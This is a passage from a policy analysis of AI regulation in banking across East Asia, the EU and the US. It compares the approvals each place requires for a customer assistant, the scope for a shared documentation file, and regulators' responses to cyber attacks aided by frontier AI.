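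Regulators can also accept a group's documents without accepting another regulator's judgment of them. MAS can examine a bank's AI framework and find it inadequate even if the bank's home supervisor has found it sound. Taiwan's FSC likewise still supervises a foreign group's branch that follows the group's AI rules.

There are good reasons for this caution. A chatbot that works well in English may give poor answers in Malay or Cantonese, and the home supervisor has little reason to check. Local customers also complain to the local regulator. But these reasons don't apply to everything in the file. Whether a supplier encrypts data or keeps proper records doesn't vary by country, so eight regulators gain nothing by asking separately.

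There seems to be no mutual recognition of rules on AI in banking comparable to what the EU and Japan have for data protection. In January 2019 they recognised each other's data protection rules as providing equivalent protection, so companies can generally send personal data between them without special contracts. This required negotiation, and Japan added extra safeguards for data from Europe.

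An easier first step would be to use supervisory colleges, the meetings that supervisors of large international banks already hold. The home regulator could share its findings there on a bank's AI suppliers and general controls, and the host regulators could then concentrate on language, local law and customers.

Because MAS's guidelines apply at group level, a Singapore bank's Hong Kong business has to consider them as well as the HKMA's expectations. This makes a single group policy more attractive, but the Hong Kong business has an additional regulator to satisfy.

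### One customer assistant in eight places

Suppose a bank wants to launch the same assistant in January 2027 in all six East Asian jurisdictions, the EU and the United States. The assistant answers questions about fees, lost cards and the customer's recent transactions. It uses a general-purpose model that runs on a supplier's servers. It doesn't assess loan applications, recommend investments or move money.

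| Place | Main instrument | Approval before launch | Binding force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | MAS guidelines on AI risk | None | Not law, but MAS can count a departure against the firm | From 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
| Taiwan | Taiwan's FSC guidelines, plus the bankers' association's rules | None under the guidelines | Guidelines voluntary; banks write the association's rules into their procedures | June 2024 |
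| Hong Kong | HKMA circular on generative AI | None, though the HKMA expects early discussion of important outsourcing | Supervisory guidance | 19 August 2024 |
| Japan | Existing law, with the FSA's discussion paper | None specific to AI | The law binds; the paper doesn't | Paper of 3 March 2026 |
| South Korea | Network separation rule, AI Framework Act and guidelines | Exemption from Korea's FSC | Rule and act binding; guidelines self-regulatory | 2013, 22 January 2026 and 22 June 2026 |
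| Mainland China | NFRA guiding opinions | The bank's own risk committee, if the use is high-risk | Below formal rules, but the NFRA enforces them through inspection | 18 June 2026 |
| European Union | AI Act's disclosure duty, plus data protection law | None from a financial regulator | Statute | 2 August 2026 for the disclosure duty |
| United States | Consumer protection law, with the OCC's framework for national banks | None | The law binds; the framework doesn't | Framework of 4 November 2026 |

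South Korea is the only one of the eight where the bank needs a financial regulator's decision about the AI before launch, because the assistant involves the customer's transactions. If it answered only general questions from published documents, the bank could keep it away from internal systems and would probably avoid this requirement.

In mainland China, the bank has to decide whether an assistant that explains fees involves customers' "direct interests", which would make it high-risk. A wrong answer about a fee can cost a customer money, so a careful bank would send the assistant to the risk committee. Either way, the bank must report the assistant to the NFRA or its local office because it serves the public. Because of the filing rule for models, the same assistant would probably run on a Chinese model in mainland China.

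#### What one common file could cover

The FSB's draft has a good outline for a common file. For each AI use, it suggests recording the purpose, what the use must not do, the model and the reason for choosing it, who is responsible, the data sources, known limitations, test results and the supplier's disclosures. For generative AI, it adds a prompt history and a way to return to an earlier version.

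A bank could use a file like this as its inventory entry in Singapore and mainland China, and to answer most questions from an examiner in Hong Kong or the United States. The file would also give Taiwan's FSC the information behind the bank's risk grade and provide the description of purpose, data and safeguards that a Korean exemption application needs. Where a bank uses the same supplier in several markets, it could attach the same set of the supplier's security documents in each.

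The file couldn't cover these local parts:

- the Korean application itself, and the step that replaces customers' identifiers with codes
- the Chinese model's filing, its separate tests and the report to the NFRA
- the route to a human employee that the HKMA expects where possible
- tests in each customer language
- notices to customers in whatever form local law requires

As an invented example of what the common file could save, suppose that preparing each place's documents from nothing takes 40 working days, or 320 days for all eight. If 25 of those 40 days go on material that is the same everywhere, the bank does that part once and the other 15 days' work eight times, for a total of 145 days. Testing a second model for mainland China might add ten days, bringing the total to 155, a little under half the original. Convergence in vocabulary can therefore save work even without mutual acceptance,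 but no common format can remove the 120 days of local work.

A bank could also build its assistant to the strictest rule everywhere. Some strict rules are easy to adopt globally, such as telling customers that they are talking to AI, offering a person and never training on personal data, but others aren't. The closest the bank could get to a single assistant would be to run an open-weight Chinese model, filed by its developer, on its own servers in each place. That could avoid the need for a Korean exemption to use an outside model and might satisfy the Chinese filing rule. But the bank would give up the leading American models everywhere to solve a problem in two places, and would have to explain its use of a Chinese model to American and European supervisors. Most banks would do better to accept two versions of the assistant.

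### AI-aided attacks as a test

National rules on cyber attacks seem the most likely to converge, because banks in different countries run much of the same software. A weakness that an attacker finds at a bank in Seoul probably exists at banks in Singapore too. In 2026, Claude Mythos and similar models made such weaknesses much quicker to find, and regulators across the region responded within about six months.

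| Place | Response | Form | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Let selected firms use AI and cloud tools to find weaknesses | One-year no-action letters | From June 2026 |
| Hong Kong | Wrote to banks about the threat | HKMA circular | June 2026 |
| Singapore | Set up a taskforce with the country's banks | Joint work with industry | July 2026 |
| Taiwan | Set out 14 controls | List of measures | November 2026 |
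| Japan | Could build on cybersecurity guidelines for financial firms | Guidelines that separate basic from desirable measures | October 2024 |

Japan passed a law in May 2025 that requires operators of important infrastructure, including those in finance, to report cyber incidents to the government. The law's main duties start later.

The regulators agreed about the threat but responded to it in different forms. An examiner can check 14 controls one by one, but a fixed list may become outdated as attacks change. A taskforce can change its advice every month, but a bank outside it may not get the advice in time. In Korea, network separation had kept banks from using the best defensive tools, and the Korean letters solved that problem, which the other jurisdictions mostly don't have.

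The measures themselves should be easier to harmonise than the forms because they don't depend on local law or language. In its draft, the FSB argued that established security practices can work even against advanced AI. These include dividing networks into sections, giving each AI agent the fewest permissions it needs, and using several layers of defence in case one fails. The FSB also asked firms to consider whether they can install security updates fast enough when attackers need less time to exploit a weakness.

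The FSB's practices nevertheless give the least coverage to the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones, although these are the risks its members most clearly share. The FSB did not develop the practices to address them, though some would help (Orrick, 2026). At the end of August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks from frontier AI in a letter (FSB, 2026).

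Differences between national rules can limit how a bank uses a frontier model to find weaknesses in its software. A security team in Singapore that wants to search the systems in all the group's offices can probably start at once on those in Singapore, under the ordinary rules on suppliers and data. For internal systems in Seoul, it may need a no-action letter, and a small branch may not meet the size threshold. In mainland China, the filing requirement may rule the model out. If the group is majority Chinese-owned, Anthropic's terms bar it from using Anthropic's models in any office. Attackers face none of these limits and can exploit weaknesses in offices the team couldn't search.

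This is the strongest practical argument for more mutual acceptance. Regulators could reasonably agree that a defensive scan approved under one regime can cover a banking group's offices in the others, provided no customer data leaves the country. Scanning program code usually requires no customer data.

After an attack, the bank also has to meet reporting deadlines ranging from one hour in Singapore to 36 hours in the United States. Its security team would be writing several versions of the same report while still trying to stop the attack.

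In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board published a common format for incident reports, called FIRE, which authorities can choose to adopt. It standardises the information that a bank supplies, but each regulator still sets its own deadline. Regulators could adopt it without changing a statute or giving up any power, so the number that do will be a fair measure of how much they want their rules to converge.
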